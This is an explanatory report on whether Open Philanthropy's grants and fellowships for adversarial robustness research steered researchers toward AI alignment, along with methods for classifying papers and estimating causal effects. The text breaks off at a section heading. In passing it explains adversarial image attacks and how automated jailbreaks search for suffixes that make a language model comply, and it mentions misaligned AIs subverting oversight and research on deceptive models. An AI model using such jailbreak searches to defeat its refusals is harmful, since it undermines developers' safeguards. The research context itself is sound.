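# Did philanthropic funding turn adversarial robustness researchers toward AI alignment?

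## Who paid robustness researchers for the sake of AI safety, and what did they hope for?

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to behave correctly on inputs chosen to make it fail. Researchers can study it as ordinary machine learning or computer security, without worrying about the long-term dangers of AI. But in the second half of the 2010s, funders who did worry about those dangers began to pay for it. The main one was Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

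Open Philanthropy gave about $6.6 million in university grants whose stated subject was robustness, and about $9 million in scholarships for doctoral students in machine learning, a few of whom worked on robustness. It hoped that the research would make AI safer and that more researchers would take up AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers intend, even when the systems become much more capable. It is hard to establish whether the money drew researchers to alignment, partly because the funder wanted several things from it.

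### From adversarial examples to alignment

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda, which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, then at Google, published in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Their image classifier labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then worked out, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error, and moved every value by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction. In symbols:

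x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y the correct label, θ the model's parameters, J the loss (a measure of how wrong the model is) and ε the size of the step, which was 0.007 on the model's scale for pixel values. The new picture looks the same as the old one to a person, but the classifier labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

A robust model would still label the altered picture "panda". The usual way to get closer to one is adversarial training: during training the developer keeps generating altered inputs like this one and teaches the model to get them right. Aleksander Madry and four colleagues at MIT gave the method its best-known formulation in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average *worst-case*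 loss small, where the worst case is the most damaging change δ that an attacker can make within a fixed budget:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Three of that paper's five authors (Madry, Ludwig Schmidt and Dimitris Tsipras) later received Open Philanthropy grants, so some of the money went to people already central to the subfield.

Open Philanthropy connected adversarial robustness to alignment in a list of research topics for scholarship applicants. The connection may not be obvious, since an image classifier has no goals to speak of and the trouble in the laboratory comes from a human attacker, not from the model. Open Philanthropy sorted much of the promising alignment work into reward learning (getting a system to learn goals too complex to write down), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and reliability, which includes adversarial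 robustness. Training tunes a model to do well on one particular distribution of inputs. Once in use, the model will meet inputs from outside that distribution, some of them from people trying to manipulate it, and it may do arbitrarily badly on them. Such failures do more harm as AI systems gain influence.

The list singles out failures that lead a system to learn its objective incorrectly as especially harmful. This is probably the tightest link between the two fields. Suppose developers train a system against a second model that scores its behaviour. If the scoring model has adversarial examples, training for a high score will tend to produce behaviour that the scoring model wrongly rates as good, even without a human attacker. A scoring model without these flaws would be a better guide to what the designers wanted.

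Even so, adversarial robustness is only partly linked to alignment. A system is robust in this sense if small changes to its input do not change its output, but the output may not be the intended one, so a system could robustly pursue the wrong goal. A funder who cared about alignment therefore had some reason to want robustness results, and perhaps a better reason to want robustness researchers, who had practice thinking about worst cases and breaking defences that looked sound.

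Open Philanthropy saw a reasonable chance that, within a few decades, AI systems would be much more capable than any group of humans across a broad range of tasks. It thought systems acting on their designers' behalf would then probably account for the vast majority of human influence over the world, and that it would matter a great deal whether they did what those designers intended. To decide what to fund, it imagined developers building such systems with methods already in common use, asked how those methods might go wrong, and looked for research that would help. It therefore saw work on existing models as preparation for much more capable ones.

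### The grants

Open Philanthropy explained most fully what it wanted from a professor in *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, which describes an early and fairly broad grant. In May 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,337,600 over four years for Liang, a Stanford computer scientist, and about three graduate students. Liang planned to choose from four topics, the first of which was robustness against adversarial attacks. The grant was part of a planned series for "top AI researchers", meant to build a pipeline of younger researchers, make progress on technical problems, and establish AI safety more firmly as a research field.

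Liang expected to spend about 20% of his research time on the agenda, so he did not have to give up his other work. Open Philanthropy disagreed with him about which problems were most promising, but it kept the agenda open and planned to continue the discussion through informal conversations about once a month and a fuller check-in every six months. It had already paid $25,000 so that he could give substantial time to the discussions that led to the grant. Renewal would depend on the quality of the work, his next steps and how well his programme had brought students into the field. Open Philanthropy wrote that the most likely reason for not renewing would be that Liang decided alignment research did not suit him or his students. It did renew, with $1,500,000 over three years. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*, a copy of the funder's grant record, repeats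 the hope for a pipeline of younger researchers, this time explicitly for alignment.

The grants for robustness alone came with far less explanation. Most of the descriptions are a sentence or two long and repeat the same phrase, research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". They do not mention any hope that the professor would change topics or that students would go into safety careers.

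A few grants differ slightly from the rest. Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* adds out-of-distribution generalization, meaning good performance on data unlike the training data. Cihang Xie's second grant pays for two graduate students in his laboratory, according to Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)*. When Chaowei Xiao moved to Wisconsin-Madison, the unspent $180,707 of his $200,000 grant went with him, according to Good Ventures' *Arizona State University — Adversarial Robustness Research*.

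The table gives the month or year of an award if a grant description or a later renewal includes it. "Robustness for safety" is shorthand for the usual wording.

| Recipient | Date and length | Sum | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry, MIT | three years | $1,430,000 | Robustness for safety | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt, Washington | three years | $730,000 | Robustness for safety (early-career) | Open Philanthropy |
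| Wieland Brendel, Tübingen | three years | $590,000 | Robustness for safety (early-career) | Open Philanthropy |
| Matthias Bethge, Tübingen | not stated | $575,000 | Robustness for safety | Open Philanthropy |
| Dimitris Tsipras, Stanford | three years | $330,792 | Robustness for safety (early-career) | Open Philanthropy |
| Shibani Santurkar, Stanford | not stated | $330,792 | Adversarial robustness research | Open Philanthropy |
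| Zico Kolter, Carnegie Mellon | three years | $330,000 | Robustness for safety | Open Philanthropy |
| David Wagner, UC Berkeley | three years | $330,000 | Robustness for safety | Open Philanthropy |
| Dawn Song, UC Berkeley | three years | $330,000 | Robustness for safety | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia, Southern California | August 2021, three years | $320,000 | Robustness and out-of-distribution generalization for safety (early-career) | Good Ventures |
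| Matthias Hein, Tübingen | three years | $300,000 | Robustness for safety | Open Philanthropy |
| Cihang Xie, UC Santa Cruz | January 2021, three years | $265,000 | Robustness for safety (early-career) | Good Ventures |
| Cihang Xie, UC Santa Cruz | January 2023 | $114,000 | Adversarial robustness in AI systems; two graduate students | Good Ventures |
| Aditi Raghunathan, UC Berkeley | August 2021 | $87,829 | Robustness for safety (postdoctoral) | Open Philanthropy |
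| Aditi Raghunathan, Carnegie Mellon | after August 2021, three years | $343,235 | Research on adversarial examples | Open Philanthropy |
| Chaowei Xiao, Arizona State | August 2022, three years | $200,000 | Adversarial robustness in machine learning systems | Good Ventures |

That makes 16 grants to 14 researchers at nine universities. Madry received more than a fifth of the money, and the three Tübingen researchers together received slightly more than he did. The funder described the recipients of at least five grants as early in their careers, and another grant supported a postdoc. A funder might choose such people to influence their careers, or simply to get good research at a moderate price.

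Open Philanthropy also gave $100,000 for machine learning security research by the Stanford professor Dan Boneh and his doctoral student Florian Tramèr and, unusually, explained why. It thought Tramèr was very strong, expected excellent security work to be very important for AI safety, and saw the gift as a "small nudge" to the field in a good direction. Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley received $1,111,000 over three years to support students, in a grant that Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* dates to December 2019. Open Philanthropy listed robustness alongside value learning and preference aggregation as topics for this grant, so only part of it counts as robustness funding. It also gave Steinhardt and three collaborators $2,351 for the technology costs of a study of attacks that a model's defenders had not foreseen. Gary McGraw's group at the Berryville Institute of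 Machine Learning received $150,000, which Open Philanthropy intended partly for a taxonomy of known attacks.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, also made a round of AI safety grants in 2015. Later, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt set up a $10 million AI Safety Science programme. Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program* describes Kolter's project under it, on why an attack developed for one model often works on others. So if Kolter's research changed after his Open Philanthropy grant, other safety funding could have influenced the change.

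Open Philanthropy kept funding adversarial work, but on different models and with a more explicit connection to alignment. It paid $45,000 for a project by Stephen Casper on large language models, according to its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative Latent Adversarial Training Project*. It later issued a *Request for Proposals* (2025) with a budget of roughly $40 million, in which adversarial machine learning is one of five clusters of topics. That cluster includes jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a language model do what its developers trained it to refuse, and tests of whether misaligned AIs could together subvert human oversight. The earlier robustness grants had left professors to make the connection to advanced AI for themselves, but in 2025 Open Philanthropy warned applicants that it might ask them to make that connection in their proposals.

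### The AI Fellowship

The Open Phil AI Fellowship supported doctoral students directly, in five classes from 2018 to 2022. According to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), fellows received a $40,000 stipend, $10,000 in research support, and tuition and fees each year through the fifth year of their doctorate. They could work on any AI topic.

Open Philanthropy chose fellows for their motives as well as their talent. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* lists the criteria as a strong academic record, technical skill, careful reasoning, and a wish to centre one's research on AI's large-scale, long-term effects. The last criterion matters most for judging the programme, because it means that fellows already differed from the average machine learning student when they were chosen. But an applicant could care a great deal about AI's long-term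 effects and have no plans to work on alignment.

Open Philanthropy gave fellows what it called a broad mandate to decide which research was most valuable. It also wanted to build a community, with gatherings once or twice a year where fellows could meet each other and like-minded researchers. The money may have been secondary for some fellows, since *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021), the call for the 2022 class, invited applications from students who already had funding but found the mission and the community appealing.

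Applications roughly doubled over the life of the programme. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* reports more than 180 applications for the first year, and its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class* reports more than 380 two years later. In each of the four years with a published number, fewer than 5% of applicants won a place.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Approximate sum | Source |
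|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | more than 180 | $1,245,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2019 | 8 | more than 175 | $2,325,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2020 | 10 | more than 380 | $2,300,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2021 | 5 | 397 | $1,300,000 | Good Ventures for fellows and sum, Open Philanthropy for applicants |
| 2022 | 11 | not stated | $1,840,000 | Open Philanthropy |

The published records for 2021 are inconsistent. Open Philanthropy announced four fellows and about $1,000,000 in funding, but profiled five people under the announcement. Good Ventures lists five fellows and $1,300,000. The extra $300,000 is about the cost of one more doctoral student, so a fifth fellow probably joined late and nobody corrected the announcement. If the 2021 class had five fellows, the programme supported 41 students in total. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five of the eleven fellows,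 which may be why that class cost less than the smaller 2020 class.

The fellowship was not limited to robustness research. The 2019 class included Andrew Ilyas, who wanted to build robust and reliable learning systems, but also Aidan Gomez, whose technical work was on scaling neural networks towards trillions of parameters. Among the 2022 fellows whom Open Philanthropy profiled, Maksym Andriushchenko had co-developed RobustBench, a standard benchmark for adversarial robustness. Adam Gleave had shown that an AI player can make its opponent fail by behaving in a seemingly random way, which is an adversarial example made of behaviour instead of pixels. Lauro Langosco, in the same class, already gave alignment as his main research interest. The fellowship could support or perhaps strengthen such a student's commitment to alignment, but it could hardly have created it.

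### Three different hopes

In its statements, the funder expressed three separate hopes: that the research would produce useful robustness results, that established professors would move towards alignment, and that students would build careers in safety.

Nearly all the robustness grants were meant to produce useful results, and most had no other stated aim. To judge whether they succeeded, one would check whether defences and tests developed on image classifiers helped with later, more capable systems, such as language models attacked with jailbreaks. The recipients' opinions about advanced AI are irrelevant to that test, because a professor could have delivered everything the grant described while staying on exactly the same topic and never thinking about alignment.

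The documents give much less support to the idea that funders hoped professors would change topic. The clearest sign is the Liang grant, where the funder's main worry about renewal was that alignment might turn out not to suit him. The "small nudge" of the Boneh gift was aimed at a whole field, so the funder could have hoped for it without expecting any individual researcher to change topic. The 2025 call invited applications from people who had "barely thought about" its topics, but it came after most of the robustness grants. Testing whether this hope came true requires a professor's research record from before and after the grant, and a way to spot relabelling, where a researcher uses the funder's terms to describe work they would have done anyway.

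The hope that the funder stated most often was for students' careers. It appears in both grants to Liang and in the design of the fellowship, and is plainest in two 2018 scholarships, worth about $159,000 together. Longterm Wiki's *AI Scholarships — Scholarship Support (2018)* describes them as part of an effort to grow technical AI safety by supporting "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers". Evidence for this effect takes years to arrive, since it consists of which jobs people take after the doctorate, what they publish there, and whether they stay. It also has to cover students who never held a fellowship, because professors' grants paid for some of them. Selecting "value-aligned" students makes the effect harder to measure, since many students who already share the funder's concerns could be expected to go into safety without its money.

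One hope can come true without the others. For example, a professor might spend the whole grant on image classifiers while two of his students leave to join safety teams. His publication list would then show no shift toward alignment.

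## What would count as a shift toward alignment?

A researcher can move toward alignment in the wording of their papers, the topics they study, their stated reasons for studying them, or the jobs they take. A grant could affect any one of these without affecting the others, and each calls for different evidence.

### Vocabulary, topic, motive and career

Vocabulary is the easiest to change. A professor who has tested image classifiers for years can relabel the work as "safe and aligned AI" while running the same experiments as before. Scientists have some reason to choose their words with funders in mind. *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (2024) examined tens of thousands of applications to two American government agencies and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, and found that those with a higher percentage of promotional words were more likely to win funding,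 even after adjustment for other differences. This correlation does not prove that the words won the funding, but applicants may well think they did. Most of the quantum physicists studied in *Hype in Science Communication* (2023) acknowledged that hype plays a pivotal role in obtaining funding.

A researcher changes topic when their experiments or proofs are about something different. This can happen without new vocabulary, for example if a student works out how to stop a system from exploiting flaws in its reward and publishes the result as ordinary reinforcement learning. Papers are better evidence of topic than grant proposals. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compares European and American programmes and concludes that funding policies clearly reshaped the funded projects but had a more moderate effect on the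 resulting publications.

Motive is harder to observe. A robustness professor might become convinced that advanced AI is dangerous but keep working on image classifiers because they think they can contribute most there. Their papers would look the same as before. Another professor might study deceptive models because the topic is fashionable. Outsiders can see only the motives that researchers state, and a researcher who wants a grant has a reason to state one that the funder favors.

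Careers can also change independently of the rest. A new graduate may join a company's safety team and spend the day breaking models, as they did during their doctorate. Another may write three alignment papers and then take a job in finance. Publication databases track such moves only roughly. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, maintains a collection of more than 280 million scholarly articles. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the collection links each author to an employer article by article, so a move shows up only if the person keeps publishing. A student who joined a safety team and stopped publishing would look much like one who had left research. The collection also sorts employers into education, companies, non-profits and governments, but these categories don't distinguish a company's safety team from its advertising team.

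### Ways to classify a paper

The easiest way to find alignment papers is to search titles and abstracts for keywords. Roytburg and Miller (2025) began this way in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They tested 114 safety terms on 75 known safety papers and 75 unrelated papers from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The terms matched 90.67% of the safety papers, but also 41.3% of the unrelated ones. The 41.3% figure must be too high for the conference as a whole, since only about 13% of all its papers passed the keyword step. Still, false positives are the typical error of this method. The list includes "testing" and "validation", which could appear in almost any machine learning paper.

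Keyword searches also miss papers that use other words, and a keyword list reflects the vocabulary of its time. Roytburg and Miller's list includes "jailbreaking", a word that a 2019 paper on attacking image classifiers is very unlikely to contain. A similar 2024 paper on language models therefore has an extra chance to match.

A second method is to count a paper's references to known alignment work. This can mislead, because a robustness paper may cite a well-known alignment agenda in its opening paragraph and never mention it again, and an outsider may solve a relevant problem without having read any alignment papers. The alignment literature also grows each year, so references to it could multiply even if the research stayed the same. Roytburg and Miller preferred to study coauthorship, partly because they considered citations a noisy signal of intellectual influence.

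Text similarity avoids fixed lists of words. A language model turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a is the embedding of the paper, b is the embedding of a reference text (or, say, the average embedding of many known alignment papers), a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are their lengths. A value of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

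An invented example with two numbers per text shows the typical error. Suppose the first number measures how much a text is about images and the second how much safety language it contains. The reference text is (1, 3) and a robustness paper is (3, 1), so their similarity is (3 × 1 + 1 × 3) / (√10 × √10) = 0.6. If the professor triples the safety language in the abstract, the paper becomes (3, 3) and its similarity rises to 12 / (√18 × √10), or about 0.89, even though the experiments haven't changed. The numbers in real embeddings rarely have such clear meanings, but the measure still cannot separate what a paper studies from how its authors describe it.

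ETO sorts articles into research fields by comparing their text with Wikipedia articles about those fields. It considers the method reliable in the aggregate but warns of questionable results for individual articles. Such errors are tolerable in an analysis of millions of articles but are a real problem when the sample is one professor's twenty papers.

The remaining option is to have someone read the title and abstract and apply a written definition, but people doing this often disagree. ETO's staff labelled 2,806 articles as relevant to AI safety or not. When other researchers relabelled 256 of them, the two sets of labels agreed for only 75%. ETO then trained a classifier using the staff's labels. More than a quarter of the articles it marked as relevant were ones the staff had labelled not relevant (73.1% precision), and it missed about a fifth of the articles the staff had labelled relevant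 (79.8% recall). Some of the rules ETO used in training also depended on the year of publication, so the date itself could affect the label and distort a comparison of papers from before and after a grant.

Language models now do much of this reading. After the keyword search, Roytburg and Miller had a model judge which papers were really about safety or ethics, and two human annotators agreed with it on 91% and 94% of a sample of 120 decisions. The remaining errors matter little in a large sample if they are random, but systematic errors are worse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives the example of a model that consistently misclassifies certain topics. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), even labels that are 95% accurate can bias a result if the errors are related to what one is studying.

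Classification errors could easily create a false shift here. Suppose a model wrongly marks 5% of non-safety papers on image classifiers as safety, and 15% of non-safety papers on language models. A laboratory that switches from images to language and does no safety work will appear to triple its safety share. Errors can even make a statistically significant fall look like a significant rise, a reversal of sign that *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) calls a "type S error".

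Stated motive gives these models the most trouble. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers, in order to show how rarely safety research deals with harm to Black people. One step asked how central the safety or ethics concern was to each paper: a side note, a goal equal to others, or the main goal. Papers that treated it as a side note dropped out. A second model, given the same instructions, agreed with the first on 85% of these decisions. But most papers passed, so the two would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

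κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two models would have agreed on about 72% of the motive labels by chance, and κ was only 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On the simpler question of whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all, κ was 0.89. The motive labels may be more reliable than 0.46 suggests, since one of the study's authors reviewed 34 of the disagreements and sided with the first model in 29. But even perfect agreement would only show that both models read the abstracts the same way, and the abstract is where researchers relabel existing work.

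### Published counts

Researchers have used these methods to count AI safety papers several times. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a significant increase since 2015. The larger counts since then differ in their sources and in their criteria for safety.

| Count | Where it looked | Safety papers | Robustness of image models included? | Reported check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI research with English titles and abstracts, 2018–2023 | About 45,000 (about 2%) | Yes | Precision 73.1%, recall 79.8% |
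| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Two databases and works linked to 11 influential papers, to November 2023 | 383 | Yes | None measured |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 papers at 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,874, plus 609 mixing safety and ethics | Yes | 91% and 94% agreement with two annotators |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 55,794 papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | 2,328 (4.2%) | Apparently some | None for the classification |
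| Silva | 69,290 papers at ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,182 (3.1%) | No | Two models agreed on 98% of decisions to keep or drop a paper |

The ETO total comes from its *Still a drop in the bucket*, which also reports growth of 312% over the period. ETO defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects in real-world conditions. This covers adversarial examples, explainability and unwanted bias, and ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists gender bias and data poisoning among the themes it found. But the definition normally leaves out research agendas, so a robustness professor's manifesto for alignment research probably would not count, even though it is perhaps the clearest sign of a new motive.

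Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, wanted to show that safety research covers far more than the danger of human extinction. They searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", added papers linked to influential earlier work, and narrowed the 2,783 candidates to 383 by reading them. To be included, a paper had to state a clear need for safe AI as part of its motivation. They concede that their own annotations introduced some bias. The motivation requirement also favours researchers who mention safety over those who do the same work without mentioning it.

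*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports on papers that a language model sorted into four classes, including one for safety problems of advanced systems and one for reliability. Silva's scheme is very similar. The forum post's count rose from 0.3% of papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, and Silva's rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Both rose especially sharply between 2023 and 2024.

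Several of the totals come to a few per cent of the papers searched, but they do not cover the same papers. Silva looked up how the new scheme had classified 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety. Only 27.3% were safety under that scheme, while 31.0% were reliability, 32.1% were general machine learning and 9.6% were ethics. Most of the disagreement must come from the definitions rather than from errors in applying them, since two different language models applying Silva's definitions put 95% of papers in the same class.

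The forum post also reports a search of the safety papers for their funders. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120, and the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, in 10. Open Philanthropy therefore paid for a good deal of safety research, but the search does not show that its grants turned anyone toward safety, because it covered only papers that the model had already classified as safety. Showing that would also require the grantees' other papers and their papers from before the grant. Most of the field's growth came from outside the safety organizations and funders on the post's list, which had links to only 150 of the 954 safety papers in 2026.

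All the conference counts leave out blog posts, preprints that never reached a conference, and most or all workshop papers. Much alignment research appears there, so the counts could easily miss a professor's first work in the field.

### Why robustness is the hard case

If Open Philanthropy's own topic list is the standard, the professors it funded for robustness were already working on alignment before they received any money, so their choice of topic could not show a shift. The alignment literature gives some support to this view. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) summarizes a 2022 survey that found five clusters of alignment research, and it lists work on adversarial training under two of them.

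Silva classified robustness work differently, as reliability if the paper is about a narrow vision model and as safety if it is about a language model or an agent. The rule is reasonable for a study of advanced systems, but under it, a robustness laboratory's switch from images to language counts as a move into safety.

Many robustness researchers had good reasons to make that switch after 2022, when chatbots came into wide use, and their methods carried over. An automated jailbreak is a search much like the one behind the altered panda picture. It can start from a request q that a language model would refuse and look for some extra text s that makes the model comply:

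max over s of p(y | q + s)

Here y is the beginning of a helpful answer, such as "Sure, here is", and p is the probability that the model gives to it. Pixels can be shifted by tiny amounts, but text comes in separate pieces, so the attacker swaps pieces in and out and keeps the swaps that work. The attacker often uses the model's gradients to guess which swaps will help. The task is still to search for an input that makes a model fail, so someone with years of practice on images could take it up without changing their views.

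Jailbreak research can still arguably be called alignment research, because a successful jailbreak shows that a model does not reliably do what its developers intended. But alignment also has to hold when systems become much more capable. Some jailbreak papers help to explain why training fails to control a model's behaviour, which may still matter for later systems. Others find another string of text that works on a current chatbot, which is closer to ordinary computer security. The word "jailbreak" in a title is not enough to tell which kind a paper is.

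The size of a shift toward alignment depends heavily on which topics count as alignment. For example, a hypothetical laboratory publishes 20 papers in the years before its grant, 15 on image robustness and 5 on other topics. Afterwards it publishes another 20, of which 6 are on image robustness, 8 on jailbreaks, 2 on deceptive models and 4 on efficient training.

| What counts as safety | Before | After | Change |
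|---|---|---|---|
| Deception only | 0 of 20 (0%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | +10 points |
| Deception and jailbreaks | 0 of 20 (0%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | +50 points |
| Deception, jailbreaks and all other robustness | 15 of 20 (75%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | +5 points |

The same 40 papers could be read as showing a transformation or almost no change. ETO's definition would give something like the bottom row, and Silva's something like the middle one. The middle row is the most impressive but also the most misleading, because the laboratory published 15 papers on attacks and defences before the grant and 14 after it, and mostly changed the kind of model it attacked. The two papers on deception are better evidence of a new interest, though they are only a tenth of the output. Such papers are rare at the main conferences, where Silva found 14 whose main subject was scheming or deception. But if one student wrote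 both and then graduated, the laboratory might never publish another.

There are so few papers that mislabelling one would move the share by five points, as much as the whole change in the bottom row.

The best remedy is probably to treat jailbreaks and image robustness as categories of their own and to fix the definitions before looking at anyone's papers. Otherwise, whoever does the counting can choose between a rise of 5 points and a rise of 50 after seeing the results. ETO has taken a step toward separate categories by adding a separate page on adversarial machine learning, according to its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

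## How can a grant's effect be told apart from what would have happened anyway?

Even if everyone agreed on which papers count as alignment, a rise in a laboratory's share of alignment papers after a grant would not show that the grant caused it. The effect of a grant is the difference between what a researcher did and what the same researcher would have done without the money. Economists call the second of these the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, so it has to be estimated from evidence such as the researcher's own past or the behaviour of similar people.

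In 2015, Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute's first round of AI safety grants. By the time it reviewed the results in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute*, it had become somewhat more concerned that researchers might relabel work they would have done anyway.

A hypothetical example shows how much the answer depends on the method. Twelve robustness laboratories receive a grant, and twelve others with similar publication records do not. Someone classifies all their papers from the three years before and the three years after the grant, then averages the share of papers on alignment within each group.

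| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 funded laboratories | 10% | 45% | +35 points |
| 12 matched laboratories | 8% | 35% | +27 points |
| Difference | 2 points | 10 points | 8 points |

Depending on the method, the estimated effect of the grant is 35 points, 10 points or 8 points.

### Before and after

The weakest method is to measure the change in the funded laboratories alone. Their alignment share rose from 10% to 45%, so the estimated effect of the grant is 35 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if the share would have stayed at 10% without the money.

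Public data are good enough for this calculation. Papers carry dates, and Open Philanthropy's database should usually give at least the date, amount and recipient of a grant, under a policy that its co-founder Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*. But the assumption is very implausible for these grants. Robin Jia's three-year grant, for example, dates from August 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT 15 months later, so roughly half of the grant period fell after robustness researchers had reasons other than the grants to switch to language models.

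The wider field also moved toward safety. Open Philanthropy remarked in *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which announced its 2025 funding competition, that it had seen many researchers switch into safety research over the previous few years. If researchers' work is only compared before and after a grant, any effect of this wider shift will be counted as an effect of the grant.

It can also be hard to say when the period before a grant ends. Percy Liang's discussions with Open Philanthropy before his main grant could already have changed his plans. Cihang Xie's second grant came two years after his first, so papers from those two years fall after one grant but before the other. The safest cutoff is probably the first serious contact with the funder, but its date is rarely public.

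### Matched comparison groups

A matched comparison group consists of similar researchers who did not receive the grant. In the example, 45% of the funded laboratories' later papers are about alignment, compared with 35% for the matched laboratories, so the estimated effect is 10 percentage points. Both groups were exposed to the arrival of chatbots, so this comparison avoids much of the problem with the before-and-after method.

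Matching assumes that the two groups would have devoted the same share of their work to alignment if neither had received the money. For that to hold, the matching has to account for everything that affected both the funder's choice and the researchers' later topics. An evaluator can match robustness researchers on their papers, citations, seniority and university, but can't tell from a publication list how concerned a researcher was about advanced AI, particularly if the researcher had so far published only on image classifiers.

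This gap probably makes the comparison unreliable for the AI Fellowship, because Open Philanthropy selected fellows partly for their motives. Two doctoral students might have the same number of papers on the same topics, but only one wins a fellowship, after explaining to the funder why AI's long-term effects matter to her. She was already more likely to enter AI safety. This selection effect, a difference between funded and unfunded people that existed before the grant, would make the fellowship look more effective than it was.

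The selection effect is harder to judge for the robustness professors, because the grant descriptions do not explain how Open Philanthropy chose them. It may have picked the best people in the subfield, which would leave few similar researchers who went unfunded to compare them with. Aleksander Madry, for example, has no obvious unfunded counterpart.

### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences compares changes instead of final levels. It subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the funded group:

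(45 − 10) − (35 − 8) = 35 − 27 = 8 points

The funded laboratories began 2 points ahead, and the subtraction removes that head start, along with any other difference between the groups that stays constant over time, so researchers often combine it with matching. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) uses both to compare biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

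The method relies on an assumption called parallel trends. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) defines it as a requirement that the average difference between the groups would have stayed constant over time without the treatment, here the grant. If it would not have stayed constant, the estimate contains an error:

estimate = true effect + (change in the funded group without the grant − change in the comparison group)

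Suppose the leaders of the funded laboratories cared more about safety and would have raised their alignment share by 32 points without a grant. The comparison group's share rose by 27 points, so the selection effect would account for 5 of the estimated 8 points and the grant for 3.

Researchers usually check the parallel-trends assumption by looking at whether the groups moved in parallel before the grant. Publication records allow this check, but passing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for parallel trends afterwards. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) warns that trends can be parallel before a treatment and diverge after it, and that groups well matched on observed characteristics may still differ in hidden ones that would cause this.

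The robustness grants are an unusually clear example of that danger. In 2019, a professor who was worried about advanced AI and one who was not could both have spent the year attacking image classifiers, the standard target at the time. When capable chatbots arrived, the worried professor had more reason to turn to alignment. Their publication records could be similar for years and then diverge after 2022, even if neither had received a grant. If only the worried professor had been funded, a difference-in-differences analysis would attribute that divergence to the grant.

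The estimate also depends on the choice of scale. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) notes that trends parallel on one scale are typically not parallel on another. The 8-point estimate assumes that, without the grant, both groups' shares would have risen by the same number of percentage points. One could just as well assume that both would have grown by the same factor. The comparison group's share grew 4.375-fold, from 8% to 35%. The same growth would have taken the funded group from 10% to 43.75%, which reduces the estimated effect to 1.25 points. The data cannot show which assumption is right. But the problem disappears if both groups start from the same share, which is a good reason to match on past alignment work.

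Open Philanthropy also made its awards in different years. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) treats variation in timing as one of the main departures from the standard method. A laboratory funded in 2021 would be a poor comparison for one funded in 2022, because the earlier grant might still be changing its work.

Difference-in-differences with a matched group is the best statistical design outsiders can use with public data on these grants, despite its weaknesses.

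### Rejected applicants

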